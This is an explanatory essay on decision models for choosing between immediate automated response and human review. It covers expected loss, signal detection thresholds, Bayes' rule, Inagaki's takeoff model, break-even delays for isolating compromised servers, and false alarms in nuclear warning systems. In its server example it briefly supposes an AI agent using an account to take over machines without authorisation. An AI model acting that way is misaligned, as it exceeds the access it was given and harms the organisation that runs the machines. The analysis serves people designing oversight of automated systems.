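# When waiting for human review costs more than automated error: the decision models

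## The choice between acting at once and waiting for a person

An automated responder detects a suspected threat and can act against it without waiting for a person. For example, security software can cut a computer off from its network, and an aircraft system can take the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. Such a system will sometimes act against something harmless. Under human review, a person examines the alarm first, and a real threat keeps doing damage in the meantime. Decision models compare the two options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. By this measure, the better option is the one with the smaller expected loss.

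An organisation has a few hundred servers and a monitor that checks activity on them. At two in the morning, the monitor flags an account that is copying password files and opening connections from one server to the next. An intruder may be controlling the account, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) may be using it to take over machines without authorisation. The account may also be running a maintenance job that someone forgot to announce. The automated responder can isolate the affected servers immediately, which stops the account but locks out every legitimate user of those machines. Or it can page the engineer on duty and leave the servers running until she has reviewed the activity.

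### The four outcomes

| | The threat is real | The event is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Responder acts** | Correct action: the loss is D(t), the damage already done | Wrongful action: the loss is F |
| **Responder does not act** | Miss: the loss is L | Correct inaction: no loss |

L is the full loss if nobody ever stops the threat, and F is the loss from isolating servers when there is no threat, mostly from the outage. D(t) is the damage a real threat has done when someone acts t minutes after the alarm. The term c accounts for the labour and interruption of getting an engineer out of bed to review the alarm.

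Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The base rate p is the share of examined events that are real threats. The miss rate m is the share of real threats on which the responder fails to act, and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless events on which it does act. Where the machine and the person need separate rates, the machine's are m_A and f_A and the person's are m_H and f_H. The share of alarms that turn out false is a different quantity from f, though people often confuse the two. In the example below, f is 1%, but about 92% of alarms are false.

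### Approval, veto and review afterwards

Engineers usually rank the arrangements between a machine that only advises and one that acts without oversight on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) gives a simplified version. At level 1 the person does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and must then inform the person. Reporting is optional at levels 8 and 9, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person.

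Levels 5, 6 and 7 lead to different results when the engineer sleeps through the page. At level 5 the system needs her approval, so the servers stay connected and the intruder keeps working until she wakes. At level 6 she has ten minutes to veto the action, and the system disconnects the servers if she doesn't respond. At level 7 the system disconnects the servers immediately, and she decides afterward whether to restore them.

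Inagaki counts the human as the final authority only up to level 5. At level 6 a person can still veto the action, but the veto is useful only if the person has enough time to use it. His example of level 6 is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system of combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The US Navy's Aegis combat system offers a choice of modes. In one of them weapon delivery is automatic but an operator has to press the fire button, and in another the ship defends itself without any operator because there is too little time for a person to react.

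Inagaki also reports a simulation in which he, Furukawa and Niwa compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for the emergency response to a ruptured steam-generator tube at a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the operators the lowest mental workload. The best level therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to minimise time or workload.

The scale ranks levels of authority but captures little about the task itself, as Smart Information Flow Technologies pointed out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore also described automation by function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. The monitor in the example may gather and score events without human involvement but still wait for approval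 before isolating servers.

### Evidence and the movable threshold

Suppose the monitor combines what it observes into one suspicion score. Takeovers tend to score high and harmless events low, but the two sets of scores overlap, because a clumsy maintenance script can look more suspicious than a careful intruder. A more accurate monitor reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, observed that the scores of dangerous and harmless air passengers also overlap, however accurate the algorithm that helps select passengers for extra screening. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold score above which the responder acts.

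Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and reached its full form in the 1950s, describes this situation with two bell curves along a line of evidence, one for noise and one for signal. Its main service is to separate two properties that everyday talk about a "good" alarm runs together. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves. The threshold is a point on the line, and the designer can move it without touching the curves. Raja Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock, in a chapter of the conference volume by Scerbo and Mouloua (1998), *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, give the standard measure of sensitivity:

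d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. A monitor that catches 90% of real threats and flags 1% of harmless events has d′ = 1.28 − (−2.33), or about 3.6.

With d′ fixed, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the organisation lowers the threshold until the same monitor catches 99% of real threats, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10%. If it raises the threshold to bring false positives down to 0.1%, detection falls to about 70%. Plotting all such pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan) therefore distinguishes two kinds of improvement. One makes the diagnosis more accurate, which here would mean a better monitor and a higher curve. The other makes decisions more useful at a given accuracy, by keeping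 the number of false alarms reasonable for the number of true cases found.

According to Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, where the threshold should sit on the curve depends on how much the distributions overlap, the base rate, and the payoffs of the four outcomes. In their example, a commuter looks at the sky and chooses between the bicycle and the car. If it rains on half of all days and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is midway between the typical rainy sky and the typical dry one. It shifts if the odds or the payoffs change. The engineer who reviews the alarm also has a threshold, though she may never have put it into words. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adjust theirs to the payoffs.

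### From an alarm to a probability

A detection rate is the probability of an alarm given a threat. The person or machine that has to decide needs the reverse, the probability of a threat given the alarm, which statisticians call the posterior probability. Bayes' rule supplies it:

posterior = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

In this illustrative example, one examined event in 1,000 is a real threat, and the monitor detects 90% of real threats with a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 events, 100 are real threats, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, for a total of 1,089 alarms. The posterior probability that an alarm is a real threat is therefore 8.3%, so about 11 alarms in 12 are false.

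The false alarms come from the large number of harmless events, not from a poor monitor. Parasuraman and Hancock calculate that at the same base rate, even a much better detector, with a 99.23% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate, would produce only one true alarm in six.

### When acting is worth it

A responder that would be wrong 11 times in 12 may still be worth allowing to act, because acting needlessly can do much less harm than waiting when action is needed.

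Write q for the posterior and B for the loss that acting prevents. When the only alternative is to ignore the alarm, B is L minus the damage already done. Acting risks the wrongful-action cost, with an expected value of (1 − q)F. Ignoring the alarm gives up an expected qB. Acting is the cheaper course when qB is larger than (1 − q)F, and rearranging gives the action threshold:

act when q > F / (F + B)

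If isolating the servers by mistake costs $50,000 and isolating them in time prevents a loss of $10 million, the threshold is 0.5%. An alarm with a posterior of 8.3% is well above it. Acting on such an alarm saves $826,000 on average and wastes $46,000. If the servers instead run the organisation's order system, so that a mistaken isolation costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 9.1%. The same alarm, with the same evidence, is now just below the threshold. Acting on it still saves $826,000 on average but wastes $917,000.

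Doctors have used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version from Pauker and Kassirer, in which a physician who can run no further tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula with H in place of F. Clinicians' intuitions often agree with it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, because it kills and there is little time. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion.

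B and H are net quantities in the medical model, and they should be net in the server example too. Isolation causes an outage even during a real attack, so the cost of that outage should be subtracted from B. If isolation stops only half of the damage, B falls to $5 million and the two thresholds become 1% and 16.7%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. Their example is the recurrent blood clot, where the diagnosis is the event that treatment should prevent. A security team could make the same mistake. Suppose half of all intruders do no serious harm. The team can count every intruder as a threat and halve the average loss, or it can count only the successful ones and keep the loss at $10 million. If it halves both p and B, it understates the expected benefit of acting by a factor of two.

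### The rule as a likelihood ratio

For a monitor that produces scores, a second form of the rule is handier. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears with real threats than with harmless events. Multiplying the prior odds, p/(1 − p), by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so the action threshold becomes

act when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] · (F/B)

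The left side now measures the quality of the evidence, and the right side depends on the rarity of threats and the balance of costs. In the example, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90, the 90% detection rate divided by the 1% false-positive rate. The required ratio is about 5 when F is $50,000 and about 100 when F is $1 million, so, as before, acting at once is better in the first case and waiting is better in the second.

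But 90 is an average over every score above the monitor's threshold. If the scores follow the two bell curves, an event that only just trips the alarm has a ratio of 6.6, and the most extreme scores have ratios in the thousands. An organisation that can see the scores need not treat all alarms alike. The National Academies' *Appendix D*, which derives the best cut-off for medical tests, places it at the score where the density of true cases times p times the burden of a miss equals the density of harmless cases times (1 − p) times the burden of a false positive. The likelihood ratio at that score equals the right-hand side of the rule.

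The table applies this to the example, using one monitor (d′ = 3.6) at three thresholds. The last two columns give the loss prevented minus the cost of wrongful actions over 1,000 events, which contain one real threat on average.

| Threshold | Real threats caught | False-positive rate | Posterior after an alarm | Net saving, F = $50,000 | Net saving, F = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 1.0% | $4.9 million | −$90 million |
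| Middle | 90% | 1% | 8.3% | $8.5 million | −$1.0 million |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 41% | $6.9 million | $6.0 million |

When isolation is cheap, the middle setting is close to the best available. When isolation is expensive, the middle setting loses money, but a stricter setting of the same monitor brings automatic action back to a gain of $6 million, though it misses three real threats in ten. A finding that the machine should not act on an alarm may therefore apply only to the threshold used. The calculation depends on the far tails of two assumed curves, which an organisation that has had only a handful of real intrusions can hardly measure.

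### Comparing the machine with the person

So far the alternative to acting has been to do nothing. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set the machine against a human decision-maker instead. Their criterion needs the miss and false-positive rates of both, together with the base rate and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, which they treat as independent of who decides. In the notation used here, the machine has the lower expected loss when

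p · m_A · B + (1 − p) · f_A · F < p · m_H · B + (1 − p) · f_H · F

This comparison always favours the engineer if she is better on both kinds of error, but it leaves out her arrival time. If she decides correctly t minutes after the alarm, D(t) is already lost, and every review adds c. The option of waiting also changes the value of automatic action. Suppose a reliable engineer would stop the intruder after a further $200,000 of damage. Isolating the servers at once then prevents $200,000 of damage, compared with $10 million when the alternative was doing nothing. Even with F at only $50,000, the action threshold rises from 0.5% to 20% if c is small enough to ignore, so the 8.3% alarm no longer justifies automatic isolation. It would if she took long enough for the damage to reach several million dollars. The break-even delay is between these two cases, at the review time where waiting and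 automatic action have equal expected loss.

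## The case for automating when people cannot respond in time

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion does not account for how long the person takes to respond. In the server example, suppose the monitor and the engineer both miss 10% of real threats, but the monitor wrongly isolates servers for one harmless event in 100 and the engineer for one in 1,000. With one threat per 1,000 events and a cost of $50,000 per mistaken isolation, the monitor's extra mistakes cost about $450 per event examined. The criterion therefore assigns the engineer the lower expected loss, whether she answers the page in one minute or the next morning, after the intruder has finished.

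Sheridan and Parasuraman offered their method for comparing modes of automation as well as for choosing between a human and a machine. Supporters of automatic action in emergencies add the person's response time to it. They can concede that the engineer has better judgement than the machine, because her judgement can't prevent damage that is complete before she decides. In that case, a cruder machine that acts in the first minute can have the lower expected loss.

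### Inagaki's takeoff model

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, added time to the comparison in papers from 1997 to 2000. He considered an aircraft whose engine fails during the takeoff run. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort the takeoff. At or above V1, the pilot should take off with reduced power and make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

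The rule is simple, but Inagaki notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time they must recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005), the pilot can judge the alert correct, judge it false, or hesitate. Under the trustful policy, a hesitating pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and under the distrustful policy, that it is working. A wrong or late decision leads to one of three losses. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. The pilot may abort a safe takeoff. Or the pilot may start to brake after V1 and run off the end of the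 runway.

Inagaki then calculated the expected loss, given an alert, for an automated system and for each kind of pilot. The ranking depends on when the alert sounds.

| When the alert sounds | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Ranking by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and automation | Distrustful pilot best, then trustful pilot, then automation |
| Below V1 but near it | Automation, and a pilot who does not hesitate | No fixed order between pilot and automation |
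| Almost at V1 | Automation only | No fixed order between pilot and automation |
| So close to V1 that nobody can stop in time | Neither | Automation best, then distrustful pilot, then trustful pilot |

In the first row, far below V1, there is time to stop either way, so a pilot who recognises a false alert can avoid an abort that the automation would carry out. In the last row it is too late to stop, and the right course is to continue whether or not the engine has failed, which the automation does. A pilot still working out what the alert means may close the throttles and overrun the runway, and one who trusts the alert is more likely to do so.

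Inagaki concluded that the pilot should make the decision well below V1, and that the computer should make it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between the two, the better choice depends on the situation. Even in the third row, where only the computer is fast enough to stop the aircraft in time, Inagaki could not prove that the computer is always better, because it may be stopping for a false alert.

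Late action is also especially dangerous on a runway. An engineer who isolates the servers an hour late still saves whatever the intruder has not yet reached, but a pilot who brakes after V1 may cause a worse accident than the engine failure would have. AINonline's *Should Pilots Rethink the Go/No Go Decision at V1?* (2015) reports that Dann Runik, a training director at FlightSafety International, told a convention of jet pilots that a major business jet manufacturer had noticed a disturbing trend in incidents where crews decided to abort at or above V1.

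A better display is a possible alternative to automatic control. The pilot has to interpret the usual "Engine failure" alert, which means stop below V1 and continue above it. Inagaki proved that if the display instead showed "Go" or "Abort", the pilot's expected loss in the last row would equal the machine's. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, confirmed by experiment that such a message works better than the usual alert. They also called it time-fragile, because a correct "Abort" message becomes wrong when the aircraft passes V1, perhaps before the pilot has acted on it.

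The three researchers also ran a flight-simulator experiment with a twin-engine aircraft. When people had full authority, some takeoffs still ended in overruns, even with the better message. No takeoffs ended in overruns when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff once it calculated that a person could no longer begin to stop by V1. This is good evidence for automation at the very end of the takeoff run, where the aircraft's instruments show how close the deadline is. A security team has no instrument that shows how far an intruder has got, so it has to estimate when human review will come too late.

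### Warnings that people do not act on

The same question arises in a car when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver has not reacted. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, wrote down the probability that each option prevents the accident:

warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer sees that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

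automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer sees that the driver is not braking)

With illustrative values of 95%, 99% and 80%, the warning prevents 75% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. The third factor can't be greater than one, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as the warning even when the computer's detection is poor.

Better detection would help both options equally, so it would not remove the difference between them. A false detection is equally likely under both (the same f), but its consequences differ (a different F). An unnecessary warning irritates the driver and reduces trust in the system, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

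Inagaki and Sheridan add that a computer can reduce its false detections by collecting evidence for longer and deciding at the last possible moment. Automatic braking allows this, but a warning has to come earlier, and on less evidence, because the driver needs time to react. Speed can therefore make an automated responder more accurate, provided its designers use the time saved to gather evidence.

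In aviation, a machine that could advise but not act failed to prevent a collision. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the crew to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the crew is expected to respond within five seconds. In July 2002, two aircraft with this system collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as instructed and the other descended despite being told to climb. Automatic control would have prevented that error. However, the system occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, and pilots may disregard an instruction when they are sure it is wrong.

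People may also respond worst when they are busiest. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, who argued in 1988 that people will have little attention to spare for an automated aid when they most need it. Laboratory results are mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to switch on the automation. But Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving this choice to people could be less beneficial than leaving it to the computer when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, which is closer to the conditions of an attack at two in the morning.

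Long periods of reliable automation can have a similar effect. Inagaki describes simulations he ran with Furukawa of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The simulated driver became less vigilant while the system worked well, and then took longer to understand an emergency. There were significantly more accidents when the system only warned the driver than when it braked after an unanswered alert, and also more than when it braked at the same moment as the alert. The result depends on how the simulation represents the driver's attention, but it suggests an organisation should not measure its engineer's response time only in drills she expects.

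### The break-even delay

The takeoff model has a fixed deadline, but in most security incidents and equipment failures the damage grows over time, so a general comparison needs to include the delay harm D(t). The comparison below uses invented figures for the server example and is not from a published study.

Automated loss = p[m_A·L + (1 − m_A)·D(0)] + (1 − p)·f_A·F

Human loss = p[m_H·L + (1 − m_H)·D(t)] + (1 − p)·f_H·F + c

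Both lines give the expected loss per event examined, first from real threats and then from wrongful actions. In the second line, c is the review cost averaged over all events. If the engineer reviews only the 1,089 alarms that the monitor raises in 100,000 events, at $200 each, c is about $2.

Suppose the machine acts before any damage occurs, so that D(0) = 0, and that both have the same miss rate m. The missed threats then cancel out, and the machine has the lower expected loss when

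D(t) > [(1 − p)(f_A − f_H)F − c] / [p(1 − m)]

The machine's extra mistakes are justified only if the delay from human review would do enough harm in each real attack. The minimum harm is the cost of those mistakes minus the cost of review, divided by the share of events that are real threats and that both the machine and the reviewer would catch.

Suppose p = 1/1,000, f_A = 1%, f_H = 0.1%, m = 10%, F = $50,000 and c = 0. Among 100,000 events, the machine isolates servers needlessly 999 times and the engineer about 100 times. The machine's 899 extra isolations cost about $45 million. Each stops 90 of the 100 real threats, so automatic action is better if waiting for the engineer adds more than about $500,000 of damage per threat stopped.

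How long that takes depends on how the damage grows. Suppose it roughly doubles every five minutes because the intruder uses each captured server to reach others:

D(t) = $1,000 × (2^(t/5) − 1), with t in minutes, up to the full loss L

The damage is $1,000 after five minutes, $63,000 after half an hour and about $4.1 million after an hour. It passes $500,000 after about 45 minutes, which is the break-even delay.

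| Base rate | Delay harm needed per threat | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | 61 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | None: the full loss is only $10 million |

Threats are ten times rarer in the second row than in the first, but the break-even delay is only about 16 minutes longer. The damage must be ten times larger to break even, which takes only about 3.3 more doublings. This is a strong argument for automation when threats spread quickly, because an organisation that overestimates its base rate by a factor of ten still places the break-even point within about a quarter of an hour of the right value.

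In general, the break-even delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1 + R/$1,000), where R is the harm from delay needed to break even. The costs and the base rate affect only the logarithm, but the break-even delay is proportional to the doubling time. Doubling F to $100,000 adds five minutes. If the damage doubled every minute instead of every five, the break-even delay would fall from 45 minutes to nine. So two people may agree on whether to automate despite disagreeing about the cost of an outage, but probably not if they disagree about how fast the intruder spreads.

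None of this holds if the damage accumulates at a constant rate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models AI agents that put questions to a busy person, and it assumes a loss of this kind, with no loss from waiting while the agent has other work on the task and a fixed loss per period after that. If the intruder did about $11,000 of damage every minute, the break-even delay at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would again be 45 minutes. At 1 in 10,000 it would be about seven and a half hours. An intruder who copies files from one server at a steady speed is closer to this case, so the engineer has much more time to respond.

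Exponential growth also has a limit, because the damage can't exceed L. With these figures, if the base rate is below about 1 in 20,000, delay would have to cause more than the full $10 million in harm to justify automation. At 1 in 100,000 it would have to cause $50 million, so review has the lower expected loss however late the engineer arrives. The posterior probability that an alarm is real is then only 0.09%, well below the 0.5% at which isolating the servers would be better than ignoring the alarm. Faster isolation can't make up for this. The monitor would have to produce fewer false alarms, or isolation would have to cost less.

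### When the engineer does not answer

So far we have assumed that the engineer always arrives after a known delay and recognises every real threat the monitor flags. Both assumptions favour human review, and small departures from them make a large difference.

Suppose the engineer wrongly dismisses one in 20 of the 90 true alarms. The 4.5 missed attacks cost $10 million each, or $45 million in total, which equals what her better judgement saved on mistaken isolations. If she dismisses more than that at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, she does worse than the machine even if she reviews every alarm instantly.

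Unanswered pages have the same effect. Suppose she responds in 20 minutes on nine nights out of ten, when the damage is $15,000, and sleeps through the page on the tenth, when the intruder does the full $10 million of damage. Her usual response is far quicker than the 45-minute break-even delay, but the average harm from delay is just over $1 million, twice the amount needed to justify automatic isolation. An organisation that compares its typical response time with the break-even delay will underestimate the case for automation. It should instead average the damage over all its response times, including unanswered pages.

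The same growth curve also weakens the case for acting at the first alarm, because damage after ten minutes is only $3,000. If the monitor spent those minutes collecting evidence and halved its false-positive rate, it would save about $250 per event examined and lose less than $3 to the delay. Automatic braking is similar in that the machine can wait longer before deciding because it can act quickly.

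An AI system that chooses for itself when to wait may not follow such a calculation. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested whether models would consult an expert when the expected score for doing so was the expert's accuracy minus a fee and a penalty for waiting. One setting combined an accuracy of 0.80 with a waiting penalty of 1.50, so even a correct expert answer left the model with a negative score. Models still sought help when a loss was certain. The test used quiz questions, but an organisation that wants a machine to act without waiting should probably set the rule in advance.

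### The argument from security practitioners in 2026

In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, several security executives argue for automation. Dov Yoran, chief executive of Command Zero, which sells a platform for automated investigation, argues that human responders cannot keep up with machine-powered attacks. The article cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from one compromised machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Most of those interviewed, including Yoran, work for companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

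Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the identity-security company Permiso, offers a reason that does not depend on speed. He says that someone who shuts down the chief executive's email worries about being fired. The person who decides bears much of the blame for a wrongful action, while the organisation bears the loss from an attack. An engineer in that position will therefore hesitate over some alarms when the organisation would want her to act. In the model's terms, she sets her threshold too high and misses more attacks. Nguyen wants organisations to give security teams more power to act when something seems badly wrong. A management-approved rule for automatic isolation would serve the same purpose, because no one on duty would have to take the blame for the decision.

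Many practitioners seem to be moving toward automation. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article, cites a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. More autonomy could mean anything from sorting alerts to shutting down servers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would allow automatic isolation.

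In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, argues that early detection achieves very little if the response still has to wait for manual approval. An organisation can automate the entire investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response. He also estimates that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. In the server example, this step alone could take the engineer past the 45-minute break-even delay.

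But Slankamenac expects AI agents to do much of this gathering. If an agent gives the engineer a summary with the evidence attached and she can decide in ten minutes, the delay costs $3,000 per threat and human approval is again the better option. Automating the investigation therefore weakens the case for automating the response, as long as someone is available to read the summary.

He would let an AI system isolate one laptop or block a known malicious domain with little or no approval. Its authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what, and some actions should be off-limits to it. In the CRN article, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks instead proposes fully automating the response to known threats and leaving new ones to people. Both restrictions strengthen the case for automation, because isolating a laptop has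 a low F and an alarm that matches a known attack is much more likely to be real.

Another reason to keep some actions under review is that errors can build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the cost per action of an AI agent that takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If h is a third of c_r, total cost in the source's example is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. The formula is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data, and it has no term for delay. Adding a delay term strengthens the case for autonomy considerably. With the value of β that the 78% implies, a waiting cost of about a fifth of c_r per reviewed action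 would make total cost lowest with no review at all. This extension is also an illustration, and it assumes that waiting does equal harm for every action, which is hardly true of an agent's routine work.

Slankamenac, also quoted in IT-Online, suggests that for processes that can tolerate an agent acting immediately, perhaps 1% or 2% of the actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. This is a share of the actions taken, not f_A. In the server example, about 92% of the monitor's actions are false positives. To reduce that share to 1% or 2% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitor would have to act on only one or two of every 100,000 harmless events while still catching 90% of real threats.

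If a responder did reach that level, the engineer's accuracy would hardly matter. At $50,000 per mistaken isolation, the responder's errors would cost $500 to $1,000 for each real threat stopped. An engineer who never made a mistake would still have to decide within three to five minutes to do better. For the order system, where a mistaken isolation costs $1 million, she would have about 17 to 22 minutes.

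## The case for human approval when real threats are rare

In the server example, with one real threat per 1,000 events, the monitor wrongly isolates servers about 11 times for every real attack it stops. With one in 10,000, it does so about 111 times, and with one in 100,000, about 1,111 times. People who favour human approval want someone to check before a machine acts because, when real threats are rare, almost everything it acts against is harmless.

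Catching more of the real threats barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all 100 real threats in 100,000 events instead of 90, that share would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it still caught 90 but flagged only one harmless event in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the share would rise to 47%. The false-positive rate therefore matters most, and researchers in two fields worked out around 2000 how low it would have to be.

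### Collision warnings in cars

Parasuraman and Hancock, in their chapter of the volume by Scerbo and Mouloua, discuss devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. One in six of their detector's alarms is true when one event in 1,000 is dangerous, but only one in 50 is true when one event in 10,000 is dangerous. If the designer then lowers the threshold to catch 99.9% of the dangers, only one alarm in 286 is true.

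They took a more realistic base rate from traffic data. Sensors in an interstate highway in Albuquerque had recorded the speeds and distances of 35,689 pairs of vehicles. Färber and Paley used these data in a simulation and estimated 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. This estimate is rough, because the recorded drivers were already reacting to the traffic ahead. At that rate, the detector that gave one true alarm in six would give about one in 30. (The chapter has one in three, which would need a stricter threshold.) Even if a device caught 99.99% of dangers and flagged only 0.01% of harmless events, only about two in three of its alarms would be true.

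Parasuraman and Hancock argue that designers should set a minimum posterior probability as well as a maximum false-positive rate. They put the minimum above 50%, because people tend to ignore alarms that are usually false and respond to them more slowly. To reach a posterior probability of 80% with one danger per 1,000 events, their detector would need a threshold at which it catches about 93% of dangers instead of 99%. The drop is small only because the detector is so accurate. The server monitor would have to miss more than half of real attacks to reach the same 80%.

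### Intrusion alarms

Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a first version of which he presented in 1999. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions occur each day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is one in 50,000.

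| Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate has to be below 1 in 100,000 events. At 1 in 1,000, a responder that isolated a workstation for each alarm would disconnect each machine on a 30-workstation site about three times a day. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records while the number of intrusions is unlikely to grow as quickly.

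Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Across the weaker systems, between about one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would have been real. The best signature detectors, which look for traces of known attacks, came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to them. These tests are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson doubted how far they applied outside the laboratory. The results still fit Gonen Fink's proposal to automate the response only to known threats.

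The base rate in this calculation is Axelsson's assumption, which he called subjective. The requirement also depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He assumed that his site's one security officer, who has other duties, would stop paying attention if more than about half of the alarms were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, steel mills and large ships, which suggested that many would stop trusting the alarms even sooner.

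His result therefore counts both for and against human approval. If 98% of alarms are false, an automated responder that acts on all of them does a lot of needless damage, but an officer who has to approve each one will soon dismiss them without looking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Human approval works only if the alarms are few enough, or the review is quick enough, for the person to keep examining them properly.

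### When a false alarm could start a war

A wrongly isolated server can go back online, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A country that launches its missiles because of a false warning may start the war it believed had already begun.

The action threshold, F/(F + B), applies here too. If launching on a false warning is as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, then F equals L. Acting can prevent at most the full loss, so B is no larger than L, and the posterior probability of a real attack must exceed one half to justify launching.

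In practice the threshold would have to be much higher. A counterattack doesn't stop missiles already in the air, and both the United States and Russia keep forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate later. Launching early therefore prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents a tenth of it, the threshold rises to 91%.

Real attacks are also extremely rare. If one warning event in a million were a real attack, the evidence would have to multiply the odds of an attack by about a million to raise its probability to one half, but the server monitor's alarm multiplies them by only 90.

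The United States has had many false indications of missile attack. When one sensor system gives a first indication, operators at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, investigate in a Missile Display Conference. If a second sensor system confirms the indication, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If confidence is high, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. Yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 add up to 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences, and no Missile Attack Conference is known to have ever taken place.

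### How the nuclear models work

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's figures to estimate that there was about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. They assumed a policy of launch on warning, under which a country fires before the incoming missiles arrive.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built on this work. They treat false alarms as random events that arrive at a constant average rate, x per year. Operators need some time to recognise each one as false, on average y minutes. Leaders have w minutes before they must launch or risk losing the ability to launch a coordinated response. If the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, then

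share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline = e^(−w/y)

In a crisis that lasts T years, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm is

1 − e^(−xT·e^(−w/y))

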